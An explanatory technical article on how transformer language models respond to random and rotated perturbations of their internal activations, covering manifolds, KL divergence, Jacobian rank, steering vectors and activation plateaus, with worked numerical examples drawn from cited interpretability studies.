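# Fragility of Transformer Activations to Random Perturbations

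## What is an activation, and what would make one valid?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer until the last layer yields a prediction. That list, treated as a vector, is an activation. Researchers who study or alter the inside of these models often assume that real text produces activations on a narrow manifold of valid states, which contains only a small share of all possible vectors, and that the model fails outside it. Where activations lie and how the model responds to them are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

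### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design as an embedding, a series of blocks and an unembedding. The embedding is a table that assigns each token a starting vector, whose length depends on the model. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) lists 896 numbers per token for the small model Qwen2-0.5B and 4,096 for OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers.

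Each block has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For example, in "On Monday, she missed her train", it can copy information about Monday into the vector for "train". The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

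After the last block, the unembedding converts the vector at the final token into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for OLMo-7B. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A vector the model computes from real text is a natural activation.

### Length and direction

Before a block uses the residual stream, it normalises it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write the step as

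h_new = h + F(Norm(h)),

where h is the activation entering the block and F stands for the attention and MLP computations. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. Take a vector with only two entries, (3, 4). Its root mean square is about 3.54, and division gives (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) has a root mean square ten times larger, and division gives (0.85, 1.13) again. The block therefore computes the same output for both. As McClendon and colleagues put it, later computation depends on the direction of an activation far more than on its scale.

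Length does matter when the block's output is added, because the h outside the brackets keeps its original size. If a block adds an output of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 2, the vector turns by about 27 degrees. The same output turns a vector of length 20 by about 3 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that normalisation removes the length from the block's input, so the block cannot adjust its output to the length of each token's vector.

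Activations also tend to get longer with depth. The squared length of a sum is the sum of the two squared lengths plus twice their inner product, so an output at right angles to the stream lengthens it. Only outputs that point consistently against the stream would shorten it. Figliolia and Millidge argue that such outputs are unlikely in a space with so many dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer over most of the depth, and nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers as common.

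The first token's activation often has a few entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, so an average that includes it can be misleading. Some newer architectures limit how much activations grow in length. In Figliolia and Millidge's experiments, activations in standard models were up to 120 times as long as those in comparable models designed to keep length and direction separate.

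A perturbation of fixed length may be large at layer 2 and trivial at layer 30, so its relative size, meaning its length divided by the activation's length, is more informative than its length alone.

### How a perturbation experiment works

The experimenter runs the model on a text up to a chosen layer, alters the vector at one token, and then runs the remaining layers. They compare the result with that of a run without the alteration. Since attention passes information forward, a change at one token can also affect every token after it.

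The simplest alteration adds a vector, which generally changes both the length and the direction of the activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, instead rotate the activation and hold its length fixed. For an activation a and an angle α, the altered vector is

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · u,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. At 0 degrees nothing changes, and at 90 degrees nothing of the original direction remains. A rotation of 60 degrees moves the tip of the vector by exactly the vector's own length, a relative size of 1. This norm-matched perturbation separates the effect of direction from the effect of scale. A third option is to replace the activation outright: Janiak and colleagues substitute points on the straight line between the activations of two different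 prompts.

The comparison can be made inside the model or at its output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim usually alter the vector at layer 2 and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. They also check their results at the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the sum over all tokens of P · ln(P/Q), where P is a token's original probability and Q is its probability after the perturbation.

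Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "late" and "early", and the undisturbed model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After a perturbation the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

"Late" is still the most likely word, so a KL divergence of this size need not change the model's top prediction. If the perturbation had reversed the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be 1.76. A small shift to 0.89 and 0.11 gives only about 0.0005, and a shift twice as large gives about 0.002, four times as much. KL divergence is also not symmetric. Exchanging P and Q in the first example gives 0.311 instead of 0.226, so experiments are comparable only if they use the same order.

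### Features, superposition and steering

Experimenters often want to push an activation in a direction that means something. The usual starting point is the idea that a model represents a property of the text, such as "is written in French", by a particular direction in activation space. The property is a feature, and the vector that stands for it is a feature direction. In the model of this idea that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an activation is a weighted sum,

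h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … ,

where each w is a feature direction and each f says how strongly that feature is present.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than this by using directions that overlap slightly, which makes the features interfere with one another. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.1, a feature of strength 5 along one adds a false 0.5 when the other is read by taking an inner product. These errors stay manageable as long as only a few features are present at once.

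No one has a list of a trained model's features, so researchers estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that they train to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. *SAEVerbalizer* gives the calculation in two lines:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

Here *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses z for the strengths of the learned features and ĥ for the rebuilt activation, and each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction. These directions are estimates, and a good evaluation score does not prove that the model itself uses them. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

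Steering changes a model's behaviour by perturbing its activations with a deliberately chosen vector, often a large one. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations while the model processed another prompt. With that vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. When they added a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

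### What a manifold is

A manifold is a smooth set, possibly curved, in which each small piece resembles flat space. In this debate, it has fewer dimensions than the space around it. The Earth's surface, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to specify any place on it. A ship can travel from London to Sydney along the surface, but a straight tunnel between the two cities would pass through the Earth's interior.

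The days of the week are the best-known example inside a language model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lay in calendar order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. When they moved an activation from one day to another along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two points, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

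However, the fitting procedure produced the curve between the seven points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked whether any activations lie on it. They collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day and found that the activations formed seven clusters, with none in between. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Seven clusters arranged in a circle are weaker evidence for a continuous manifold than the fitted ring suggests. Even a complete ring would describe only one property of the text, whereas the narrow-manifold claim concerns every activation that text can produce.

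### Two claims in one phrase

The first claim in "narrow manifold of valid states" is that natural activations form a thin set that takes up a negligible part of the surrounding space. Researchers test this geometric claim by collecting activations and measuring their shape, including the number of dimensions in which they vary. The second claim is that the model behaves badly outside that set. This claim is about the function that the remaining layers compute, and testing it requires an intervention.

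A small example shows that the first can hold without the second. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and y is 0 in every natural activation, so the natural activations lie on a line in the plane. If the rest of the model computes f(x, y) = x, moving off the line by changing y has no effect on the output. If it computes g(x, y) = x + 100y instead, changing y by 0.01 affects the output as much as changing x by 1. The two functions agree on every natural activation, so we couldn't distinguish them using any amount of natural text.

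The second claim can also hold without the first. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 in the plane, so they vary in every direction, and the model computes x inside the disc and x + 100(r − 1) outside it, where r is the distance from the centre. Natural outputs lie between −1 and 1, but at r = 1.1 the output is about 10. The model fails just outside the set of natural activations, even though that set is not thin in any sense.

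Trained networks contain counterparts to the harmless function f. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, any change δ with W(h + δ) = Wh has no effect on the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats departures from the natural distribution as harmless when they lie entirely in directions that don't affect behaviour, and as potentially pernicious when they activate pathways that natural inputs leave unused. An activation stretched to ten times its normal length may not match any that text produces, but after normalisation the next block receives practically the same input.

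A large KL divergence shows that the output changed, but not that the model is behaving badly. Moving an activation from the Monday cluster to the Tuesday cluster should change the predictions and raise the divergence, even though both the starting and ending activations are natural. Whether the text became incoherent has to be checked separately. A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the model is working normally either, since *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that an intervention can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

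Existing work gives some reason to doubt the strictest version of the second claim. If the natural set were thin and the model failed immediately outside it, almost any random push would do serious harm, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions almost never runs along a thin set. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim find natural activations on activation plateaus, regions where small pushes barely change later layers. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, start from the observation that models still write coherent text after interventions such as steering.

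## How much damage should a random push do?

If the strictest version of the narrow-manifold claim is true, almost any random push should do serious damage. To test that, we need to know how much damage to expect if the model doesn't fail outside the natural set. We can estimate this from high-dimensional geometry. A random push spreads its length over thousands of directions, so very little of it lies along any one direction that matters.

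### Why a random direction misses almost everything

An isotropic random direction u is a unit vector that is equally likely to point anywhere in d-dimensional space. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. The same holds for the projection of u on any direction fixed in advance, such as a feature direction or the activation itself, because we can rotate the axes until the first one points along it.

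With 4,096 dimensions, the typical projection is 1/64, or about 0.016. The projections closely follow a bell curve, with about 95 per cent between −0.031 and 0.031. In Qwen2-0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, the typical projection is 0.033.

A random push is therefore almost at right angles to the activation. If the push is r times as long as the activation, it turns the activation by arctan(r), which is 5.7 degrees for r = 0.1 and 45 degrees for r = 1. It also lengthens the activation by a factor of √(1 + r²), which the next block's normalisation divides out. This shrinks the component along the original direction to 99.5 per cent of its former size for r = 0.1 and 71 per cent for r = 1.

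Suppose an activation of length 100 has a reading of 20 along some feature direction. A random push of length 100 typically changes that reading by about 1.6. After normalisation back to length 100, the reading is about 14, give or take 1.1. The feature is weaker but still easy to read, even though the push was as long as the activation. Norm-matched rotations do more damage at the same relative size. A rotation of relative size 1 turns the activation by 60 degrees, which leaves only 50 per cent of the original component.

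### The average push and the worst one

The same geometry explains an older finding that image classifiers tolerate random noise well but fail under tiny, carefully chosen changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a random change has to be. If an image with d dimensions is at distance D from a flat boundary between two labels, the shortest push that changes its label goes straight towards the boundary and has length D. A random push of length t gets only about t/√d closer to the boundary, so it has to be about √d · D long to change the label. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 64 times the length of the shortest push.

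They also considered an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions. Their estimates matched the behaviour of several image networks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

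The proof covers curved boundaries only if they curve very slightly. For a single random direction, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the distance D, which is more than 20,000 times D in 4,096 dimensions. We can't assume a language model's boundaries are that flat. A sharply curved boundary could lie close to the activation in many directions at once, and random pushes would then reach it much sooner.

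A calculation with the Jacobian avoids boundaries altogether. The Jacobian J is the matrix that gives the first-order change in a later layer, or in the output, for a small change in an activation. It stretches d mutually perpendicular input directions by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, its singular values. A random push of length s puts, on average, s²/d of its squared length on each of these directions. The mean squared response is therefore

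s² · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²) / d = s² · ‖J‖²_F / d,

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. A push of the same length in the worst direction gives s² · σ₁². Dividing the first by the second gives

average response / worst response = (‖J‖²_F / σ₁²) / d.

The quantity in brackets is the stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions share the strongest response. If the stable rank is 40 and d is 4,096, the average squared response is about 1 per cent of the largest. A random push therefore moves the later layer about a tenth as far as the worst push of the same length, and it must be about ten times as long to have the same effect.

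A Jacobian with a stable rank of 40 can still respond to all 4,096 directions. Forty singular values of 1 and 4,056 zeros give a stable rank of 40, but so does one singular value of 1 with 4,095 values of about 0.098. The second Jacobian responds to every direction, yet the mean squared response to a random push is the same in both cases.

Real models appear to be at least this uneven. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks to follow a perturbation from the first layer to the last. They report the effective rank, a related count that is never smaller than the stable rank. It is 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training, so training greatly widened the gap between the average and worst directions. For Llama, a random push at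 the first layer should move the final layer at most 1/25 as far as the worst push. But the gap depends on the layer, because the effective rank of Llama's last block alone is about 436.

These figures are rough because Fernando and Guitchounts computed each block's Jacobian for a single token without any preceding text, and averaged over 1,000 samples. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that averaging can change singular values drastically. They construct an example in which each matrix's singular values fall rapidly, but the average of many such matrices has nearly equal ones. They also computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models and found that the average matrix's singular values differed from those of the individual matrices.

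Fernando and Guitchounts cite another low estimate, a stable rank of about 1 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B, from *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025). That paper uses a "detached" Jacobian, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values. This Jacobian reproduces the output exactly, but it doesn't measure how the output responds to a push.

### From activations to probabilities

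For KL divergence, the first-order term is zero. KL divergence cannot be negative and equals zero when there is no push, so an unperturbed activation sits at the bottom of a bowl. The first term that matters is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

Here δ is the push and J is the Jacobian from the activation to the final layer. H is the covariance of the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and it measures how strongly a change at the final layer alters those probabilities. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that G is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at zero push. Averaged over random directions, the formula gives ½ · s² · tr(G)/d, where tr(G) is the sum of G's eigenvalues. The worst direction gives ½ · s² · λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

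For a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the formula reduces to ½ · 0.9 · 0.1 · x², where x is the change in the gap between their scores. Lowering the first probability to 0.89 takes a change of about 0.107, for which the formula gives the correct KL divergence of 0.0005. Lowering it to 0.6 takes a change of 1.79, for which the formula gives 0.144 instead of the true 0.226.

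In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested the formula on small pushes in 11 models from six families. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also used the geometry to predict how much less unwanted change one kind of steering causes than another. As the interventions grew, the measured advantage fell to 92, 86 and then 76 per cent of the predicted advantage.

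The eigenvalues of G are very uneven too. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an effective rank between 2 and 17 per cent of the dimension in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2 per cent, well under the 1.2 per cent maximum set by keeping only the 50 strongest directions. On the usual definitions of effective rank, a small random push causes, on average, at most these percentages of the KL divergence caused by the worst push of the same size.

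### Does most of a random push vanish?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the stronger claim that 86 to 94 per cent of a random push falls in the Jacobian's null space, the set of directions that the Jacobian maps to zero. That part of the push has no first-order effect on the output.

However, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated this null space from the covariance matrix of activations from 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. They counted the singular values above 0.01 and treated all remaining dimensions as null. The covariance matrix describes where natural activations vary, but a direction in which they don't vary can still affect the output. In the earlier example g(x, y) = x + 100y, natural activations never vary along y, so this method would place y in the null space, although the output is a hundred times more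 sensitive to y than to x. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that their low-variance dimensions match the true null space.

The number of prompts also limits the result. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts give at most 199 non-zero singular values, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null whatever the model computes. The published percentages don't match the paper's formula. For a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 98.6 per cent, but the paper reports 94.3. All six reported fractions equal 1 − rank/1,000, which would be correct for a space of 1,000 dimensions.

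Their measurements show that random pushes change the output logits, the token scores before softmax. They steered a model with a vector v and then added a random vector of the same length at right angles to v. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition moved the logits 54 to 84 per cent as far as v had. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the range was 85 to 105 per cent. Some of this movement may be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

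They read the logit results differently, because the added vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as a random comparison did. But the comparison replaced v with a random vector instead of adding one. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, replacing one with the other makes a change √2 times as long as either, so equally effective directions would give a ratio of about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

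Their main experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a push can shift many logits without changing a particular trait. Adding the random vector made little difference to how classifiers scored the generated text for traits such as formality and politeness. The stable rank is a better basis for predicting the damage from a random push than the figure of 86 to 94 per cent, which doesn't measure what the model ignores.

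### How much of a random push stays on the manifold?

Suppose the natural set is a manifold of k dimensions. Near any activation it looks like a flat space with k perpendicular directions. A random push has on average 1/d of its squared length along each direction, so k/d of its squared length runs along the manifold. For d = 4,096, that is about 1 per cent if k is 40 and about 10 per cent if k is 400. Venkatesh and Kurapath's ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama are better understood as a crude estimate of k, which would give about 1.5 per cent.

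The rest of the push leads off the manifold. Let a be the typical factor by which the later layers stretch a small push along the manifold, and b the factor for a push away from it. The mean squared response to a random push of length s is

s² · [k · a² + (d − k) · b²] / d.

With k = 40 and d = 4,096, the second term is larger unless a is more than ten times b. Random pushes therefore mainly test how the model behaves off the manifold, the subject of the second narrow-manifold claim. A weak response means that b must be small, but a strong one could come from either a large b or a very large a. Covariance-matched pushes are also random, but they vary most where natural activations vary most, so a larger share of each push lies along the natural set. Comparing the two kinds of push helps to separate a from b.

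Adding a random vector, however small, almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. This is because prompts are sequences of discrete tokens and therefore countable, while the points of a continuous space are not. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the pushed activation is far from natural ones or that the model handles it badly.

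### Four accounts and their predictions

In the first account, activations normally lie near a thin manifold, and the model fails when they leave it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a mild version, in which the model's capability is multiplied by a validity factor between 0 and 1 that falls as steering moves the activation away from the manifold. The paper assumes this decline and does not specify the manifold's shape. The factor falls slowly if the steering direction runs parallel to the manifold and quickly if it cuts across it. Since a random push cuts almost entirely across the manifold, it should damage the output more than an equally long push along it.

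The second account also assumes a thin manifold, but it predicts the opposite response when an activation leaves it. Finlayson and colleagues propose that later layers move displaced activations towards regions that produce coherent text. In this account, a basin is a region that later layers compress, so that nearby points end up closer together than those around them. A push that stays inside the basin should fade from layer to layer, while one that crosses into another basin should change the output abruptly but leave the text fluent. Fading alone would not confirm this account, because a Jacobian with a low stable rank already shrinks most random pushes relative to the worst ones. The account's distinctive prediction is that displaced activations come to resemble natural ones.

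A third possibility, which does not require a manifold, is that the model represents text with sparse features and later layers react to a feature only above a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue for this kind of feature-specific error correction. If the threshold is 5 per cent of the activation's length, a push straight along the direction of an absent feature crosses it at a relative size of 0.05. If 100,000 feature directions are scattered randomly through 4,096 dimensions, the largest chance projection of a random push on any of them is about 0.07 of the push's length. Normalisation reduces this to about 0.05 when the push is as long as the activation. The first false feature therefore appears at a relative size of about 1, some 20 times the size needed along the feature direction. This estimate ignores existing interference and genuine features that drop below the threshold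 as the activation turns.

In the last and simplest account, natural activations form a cloud that is wide in some directions and narrow in others but has no sharp edge, and the model responds smoothly everywhere. The matrix G then describes the effect of small pushes in every direction. The effects of larger pushes may gradually depart from its predictions, but the model never suddenly fails.

| Account | Small random push | Larger random push | Gaussian synthetic activation |
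|---|---|---|---|
| Thin manifold, failure outside | Damage almost at once | Text breaks down | Poor output from the start |
| Thin manifold, later layers pull back | Effect fades over the layers | Abrupt change to another fluent output | Becomes more like a natural one in later layers |
| Sparse features with thresholds | Almost no effect | Effect sets in once features cross thresholds | Less tolerant of pushes, because it isn't built from a few strong features |
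| Elongated cloud, smooth response | KL divergence grows with the square of the length | Change continues without an edge | Treated much like a natural one |

The synthetic activation in the last column is a random vector drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. It lies in the same elongated cloud but lacks any finer structure. A model could also fit more than one account, for example by having thresholds for features and also pulling activations back.

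### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

The effect of a random push can be disproportionate in three senses, and a model can be fragile in one sense but robust in another.

If a random push does more damage than an equally long natural difference, that would be strong evidence for failure off the manifold. To test this, we can subtract one natural activation from another, scale the difference to the length of the random push, apply both pushes to the same activation, and compare the KL divergences. The natural difference usually carries information that should change the prediction, whereas the random push carries none, so under the smooth account we would expect the natural difference to have the larger effect.

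Such comparisons need perturbations of equal length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee replaced an early activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and then with a random vector at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction raised the KL divergence more. Using the difference between two natural activations as the comparison also has a weakness, because a scaled-down difference moves the first activation only part of the way towards the second. If natural activations lie in separate clusters, the result may fall in the empty space between them.

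**A random push can do more damage than small pushes predict.** For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length. If a push of relative size 0.02 gives 0.0005, one of 0.2 should give 0.05, and a measured value of 0.5 would be ten times that prediction. A modest excess would not be surprising, because the true divergence for the larger change in the two-token example was 1.6 times the quadratic prediction, without any edge inside the model.

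A robust model can also look fragile in this sense. Janiak and colleagues found stable regions in which small changes to the activation barely alter the output, with boundaries that sharpen during training. Inside such a region the effect of a small push is close to zero, so almost any change under a longer push exceeds the extrapolation. That excess is evidence of a boundary, as the second and third accounts predict, but the model may still tolerate longer pushes than a smooth one would. The relative size of the push at which the output changes is therefore as important as the ratio.

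**A random push should do more damage to a natural activation than to a synthetic one.** The experimenter keeps the push fixed and changes the starting activation. Finlayson and colleagues use three kinds of synthetic activation: one with a random direction and a natural length, one that mixes coordinates from different natural activations, and one that is Gaussian. If only the first kind responds differently from natural activations, the broad shape of the activation distribution may be enough to explain the result. A difference from the Gaussian kind suggests that finer structure matters.

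The sign of that difference depends on which account is right. If the model fails outside a thin manifold, a push should add more damage to a natural activation than to a synthetic one, which is already outside the manifold. If later layers protect natural activations, it should add less. Under the smooth account, natural and Gaussian activations should respond about equally.

KL divergence can distort this comparison because it depends on how confident the original prediction was. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the factor in the quadratic formula is about 0.01, but if both have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.25. The same small change in the scores therefore produces about 25 times as much divergence when the tokens are equally likely. If synthetic activations produce less confident predictions, they can seem more fragile for that reason alone. The comparison should therefore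 either match confidence or also measure the change inside the model.

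## What happens when activations are pushed in random directions?

On geometric grounds, a random push should do much less damage than the worst push of the same length. In experiments, trained models tolerate random pushes even better than this. Rotating a natural activation by tens of degrees can have little effect on the model's prediction, but past a certain angle the effect grows quickly.

### A flat stretch of 40 degrees

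Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported an early measurement on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran the model on 10-token excerpts from web pages and rotated the last token's activation after the first block without changing its length. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such flat stretch when they started from random vectors drawn from a normal distribution instead of real activations.

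A 40-degree rotation is a large push, because it moves the tip of the activation vector by 0.68 of the vector's length. To turn the activation equally far by adding a perpendicular vector, an experimenter needs one 0.84 times as long as the activation (tan 40° ≈ 0.84).

Geometry partly explains this tolerance. After the rotation, 77 per cent of the original component remains, and an isotropic random direction typically changes the component along any fixed feature direction by only 2.3 per cent of the activation's length.

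KL divergence grows with the square of the push's length, so every smooth response starts flat, and a flat start doesn't prove there is a plateau either. But if this relationship held all the way to 90 degrees, a rotation of 20 degrees would produce 6 per cent of the final divergence and one of 40 degrees would produce 23 per cent, so a smooth response should be plainly visible by 40 degrees.

The comparison with synthetic starting points is the most informative part of the experiment because only the starting point differed. Differences in the model's confidence could have distorted the KL divergences, but Heimersheim and Mendel saw the same contrast when they measured how far the activations moved in a late layer.

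Two details of the method still matter. They didn't fix the lengths of the activations, so natural and synthetic starting points may have differed in length as well as in structure. They also built most of their directions by drawing a new activation and subtracting the starting one, and their random draws had roughly the covariance of natural activations. "Random" therefore doesn't mean isotropic here, and more of each push probably ran along directions in which natural activations vary. They warn that the result may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly away from its usual activations. (They also compared different directions from the same starting point, which is a separate question about what the model is sensitive to.)

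### Borders between natural activations

If each natural activation sits on a plateau, there should be borders between plateaus. Janiak and colleagues looked for them in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They didn't use random directions. They took the last token's activation after the first layer and moved it in a straight line from its value A for one prompt to its value B for another. At each of 50 points along the way, they ran the remaining layers on the first prompt and measured

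d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Here α runs from 0 to 1, and F gives the last layer's activation for a given starting activation. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1. If the output changes at a steady rate, the curve is a straight line with slope 1. If the output stays constant for the first and last 40 per cent of the path and changes only in between, the slope in the middle is 5.

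Two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", with one ending in "very" and the other in "in". As the activation moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed near either end and jumped in between. Another pair differed only in whether a dusty book gave off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", and the curve of output change was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activations in the first pair lie in different stable regions and those in the second pair lie in the same one. Because they divide each output change by d(1), the change at the end of the path, the curve doesn't show how far the output moved overall, so a straight line may be a magnified view of small changes inside a single region. The curves for similar and dissimilar pairs differed less in the larger Qwen2 models, which Janiak and colleagues suggest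 is because more capable models distinguish even between very similar prompts.

The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books. In both model families, the median curve was steeper for larger models. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the stable regions come from training rather than from the architecture alone. The curves steepened during training and levelled off earlier for OLMo-1B than for OLMo-7B.

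A steeper median could mean that existing borders sharpen or that more pairs end up in different regions. To see which, Janiak and colleagues coloured two-dimensional slices of OLMo-7B's activation space by the output each point produced. In the untrained model, the colours changed smoothly. By 2.75 trillion training tokens, the slices had patches of nearly uniform colour with sharp borders. A few patches also seemed to have split during training, so both changes may contribute.

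The regions are large compared with the network's finest structure. Many MLPs contain gates, units that control how much of the signal passes through. On a path between two unrelated prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer changed sign, while the output typically crossed only one border between regions. A plateau is therefore not a single patch on which the network is exactly linear.

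These paths aren't directly comparable with the 40-degree rotations, because each one leads towards another natural activation and the angle at which it meets a border depends on how far apart the two activations are. If they are equally long and perpendicular, the midpoint is 45 degrees from each. The midpoint is also only 71 per cent as long as either activation, so later blocks change its direction more easily, which may contribute to a jump near the middle.

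### MLPs produce the plateaus

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, show which parts of the network are responsible. The experimenters used pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. They rotated that token's activation from one value to the other and changed its length gradually along the way, so that it never became unusually short. At a later layer, they computed the relative distance

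d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where x is the activation at that layer for a given step, and A and B are the activations that the two unaltered texts produce there. If x is 1 unit from A and 9 units from B, d is 0.1. A value near 0 means that x is close to A, and a value near 1 means that it is close to B. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because x could lie halfway between them or far away from both.

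The plateaus form gradually, as each layer flattens the two ends of the curve a little more and makes the border between them steeper. When the experimenters held the number of layers between push and measurement constant, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, but late layers still sharpened it. This is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim push at layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer. So a push at a late layer may look more harmful only because fewer layers follow it.

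Several layers can together produce a sharp border between A and B even if no single layer has a sharp threshold. For example, let t be the activation's position between A and B, and suppose that each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005 over four layers, while a point at exactly 0.5 stays where it is. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer, about 5 after four and about 58 after ten. No real layer follows this formula exactly.

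To test the attention and MLP parts of each block separately, the experimenters froze one at a time. When they replaced the attention output in every layer with its average over all the steps from A to B, so that it stayed constant from step to step, the curves kept nearly the same shape. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

Attention's small effect wasn't obvious in advance, because attention uses a softmax to set how much information it takes from each token, and a softmax can produce plateaus of its own. With two tokens, a score gap of −5 gives the first token a weight of 0.007, a gap of 0 gives it 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993. The weight changes rapidly when the gap is near 0 and hardly changes when the gap is large in either direction.

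However, these experiments alter only the last token's activations. Those of earlier tokens stay the same, so attention can change how it weights them, but the information it draws from them is unaltered. A change to a token in the middle of a text can reach later tokens only through attention, so attention may play a larger role there.

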